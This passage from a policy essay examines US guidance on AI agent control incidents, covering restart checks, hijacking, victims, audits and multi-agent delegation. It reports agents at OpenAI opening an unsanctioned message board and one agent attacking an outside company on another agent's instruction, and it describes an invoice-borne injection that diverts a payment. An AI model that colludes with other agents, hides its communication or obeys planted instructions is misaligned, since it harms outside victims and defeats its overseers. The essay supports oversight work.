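The agencies recommend that developers have independent auditors and evaluators assess their controls, their monitoring and how staff detect incidents. This would extend outside scrutiny to a developer's safeguards, which METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI did not cover.

Senior leaders should also allow a training run, test or deployment to start or resume only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. The agencies don't say what level is satisfactory. One risk assessment can cover several runs, which is practical, but the agents and their tools may change between the first run and the last.

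#### Proof of containment before a restart

Before any agent restarts after an incident, the operator should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work. The operator should also show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. Leaders should record the decision to restart and the risk they have accepted.

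This standard would have been hard for OpenAI to meet in July, when agents had a new message board about a day after tests resumed. A replay alone might not have been enough, because it shows that the controls stop the old sequence of actions, but an agent may try a different one next time. After the replay, the operator should also let fresh agents attempt the same task many times in a sealed copy of the environment.

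Exact repetition is difficult because AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions. Participants raised this problem at a NIST workshop in May 2026, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports. They also noted that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services. For the insurer, a convincing restart test would cover every service the payment agent can reach.

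Investigators should check key facts themselves and cross-check them with models from a different family. METR and Redwood had instead relied heavily on a model that took part in the attack. The agencies add that recovery from incidents during training shouldn't reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make future misbehaviour harder to detect.

### The victims and the hijacked agents

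Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices exclude hijacking from the definition of a control incident, are written for AI laboratories and not for the organisations that the laboratories' agents harm, and lack an identity layer. These objections need an answer, even though Parnes, co-founder and chief operating officer of the security vendor Mitiga, has a commercial interest in companies worrying about such attacks.

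The agencies do not count hijacking as a control incident. In a footnote, they treat an action that results from planted instructions as "instructed", because an adversary directed it. Suppose the insurer's payment agent sends $1,900 to an accomplice's account. This is a control incident if the agent acted on its own initiative, against the insurer's rules, but not if it followed an instruction hidden in an invoice, even though the payment is the same.

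The agencies' stated purpose explains much of this. They wrote the practices to help the frontier AI industry deal with incidents in which its systems "do not act as intended or authorized", and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. Existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents covers outside attackers. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that different causes may need different investigations even when the results look alike. An investigator looks for whoever planted the text after a hijacking, but examines the agent's training, task and environment after an uninstructed action.

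The separation is reasonable once the cause is known, but the insurer won't know the cause when the alarm sounds. Its staff need to stop the payment, revoke the agent's credentials and keep the traces before they find out whether the invoice contained an instruction. A company would be wrong to run two response plans and wait to see which applied.

Instructions that pass between agents are harder to classify. One of OpenAI's agents went ahead with an attack on an outside company because another agent told it to. The other agent wasn't its operator, and whether it was an "adversarial source" is debatable. The definition covers actions by several agents, so it is sensible to judge the group as a whole by whether any person, inside or outside, had directed it. But an insurer that receives instructions from a plumber's agent may not be able to tell whether they came from a person.

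Parnes's complaint about victims is only partly right. Under practice 8, a developer should notify every organisation whose systems its agents compromised, even one that wasn't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with that organisation's security staff. Practice 2 includes a channel for victims to report incidents to the developer. But the agencies suggest these duties for developers, and give victims no instructions on what to check in their logs or how to tell an AI agent from a human intruder.

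A reader who expects the document to be complete can fairly criticize it for lacking an identity layer. However, its practices do cover credentials, and NIST published its tenets for agent identity eleven days after the document.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response. NIST is considering a part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. If the guide includes both, a company could use it whether or not someone had hijacked its agent.

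Australia's equivalent has a similarly narrow scope. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals-intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026 for organisations that test AI for cyber work. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and tells operators to test their emergency shutdown. It explicitly excludes systems in live use, which the directorate covers in separate guidance. Neither government wrote its testing guidance for cases such as an insurer whose agents already make payments to customers.

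### Voluntary practices and compulsory audits

Developers can choose which of the US practices to adopt, whom to hire and what to disclose. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. How much an auditor learns still depends on the records it can see and the standard it applies.

Compulsory requirements also take longer to introduce. The US agencies published their practices about three months after the July attack on Hugging Face and can revise them without a new law, while the first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. Annual audits are also poorly suited to systems that change quickly. If a developer releases a new version every two months, an audit that examines only the current version misses five of the six versions released that year. The US practices tie checks to events, such as the start of a training run or the restart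 after an incident. An audit could use the same triggers, with a yearly examination to confirm that staff had carried out the checks.

The difference between voluntary and binding practices may shrink. The National Law Review article, by lawyers who advise companies, predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, though no court decision yet supports this. The new definitions could also appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A company that ignored the practices and then had an incident would have to explain why it ignored them.

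The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would legally require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. These reports would help other companies learn from failures, but only after the harm has occurred. The reporting requirement wouldn't make suppliers test their systems.

### Delegation and interaction are mostly missing

None of the ten US practices is devoted to delegation. Giving each agent only the access it needs limits what a delegated agent can do, but it doesn't show that authority narrowed each time it was delegated. An insurer could give its payment agent sensible permissions and still be unable to prove that the claims manager had authorised a particular payment. The agencies know about the problem, since participants at the NIST workshop discussed how to trace work that passes through several agents.

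Interaction gets more attention. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels, preferably with infrastructure that each run uses only once. They also recommend that developers check after an incident whether similar agents took part. These measures would have made OpenAI's message board less likely and easier to discover. But they address unauthorised contact, and the insurer's agents are supposed to talk to one another. None of the ten practices is about comparing a group of agents with its individual members, so a developer could adopt all ten without measuring an interaction effect.

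A cascade of errors might not count as a control incident. If the intake agent misreads $1,400 as $1,900 and the payment agent pays $1,900, the customer receives the wrong amount even though both agents stayed within their limits and no safeguards were compromised.

Illinois requires an annual independent audit, but the auditor tests delegation or interaction only if the audit's criteria include them. Reid and colleagues come closest to addressing these topics, and they identify multi-agent evaluation as unfinished research.

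Until a regulator writes such criteria, companies can put them in contracts. Participants at the NIST workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. The insurer could go further by requiring members of its claims platform to supply a test copy of each agent, provide a new attestation after every significant change, and allow the operator to run the members' agents together and publish the failure rate.
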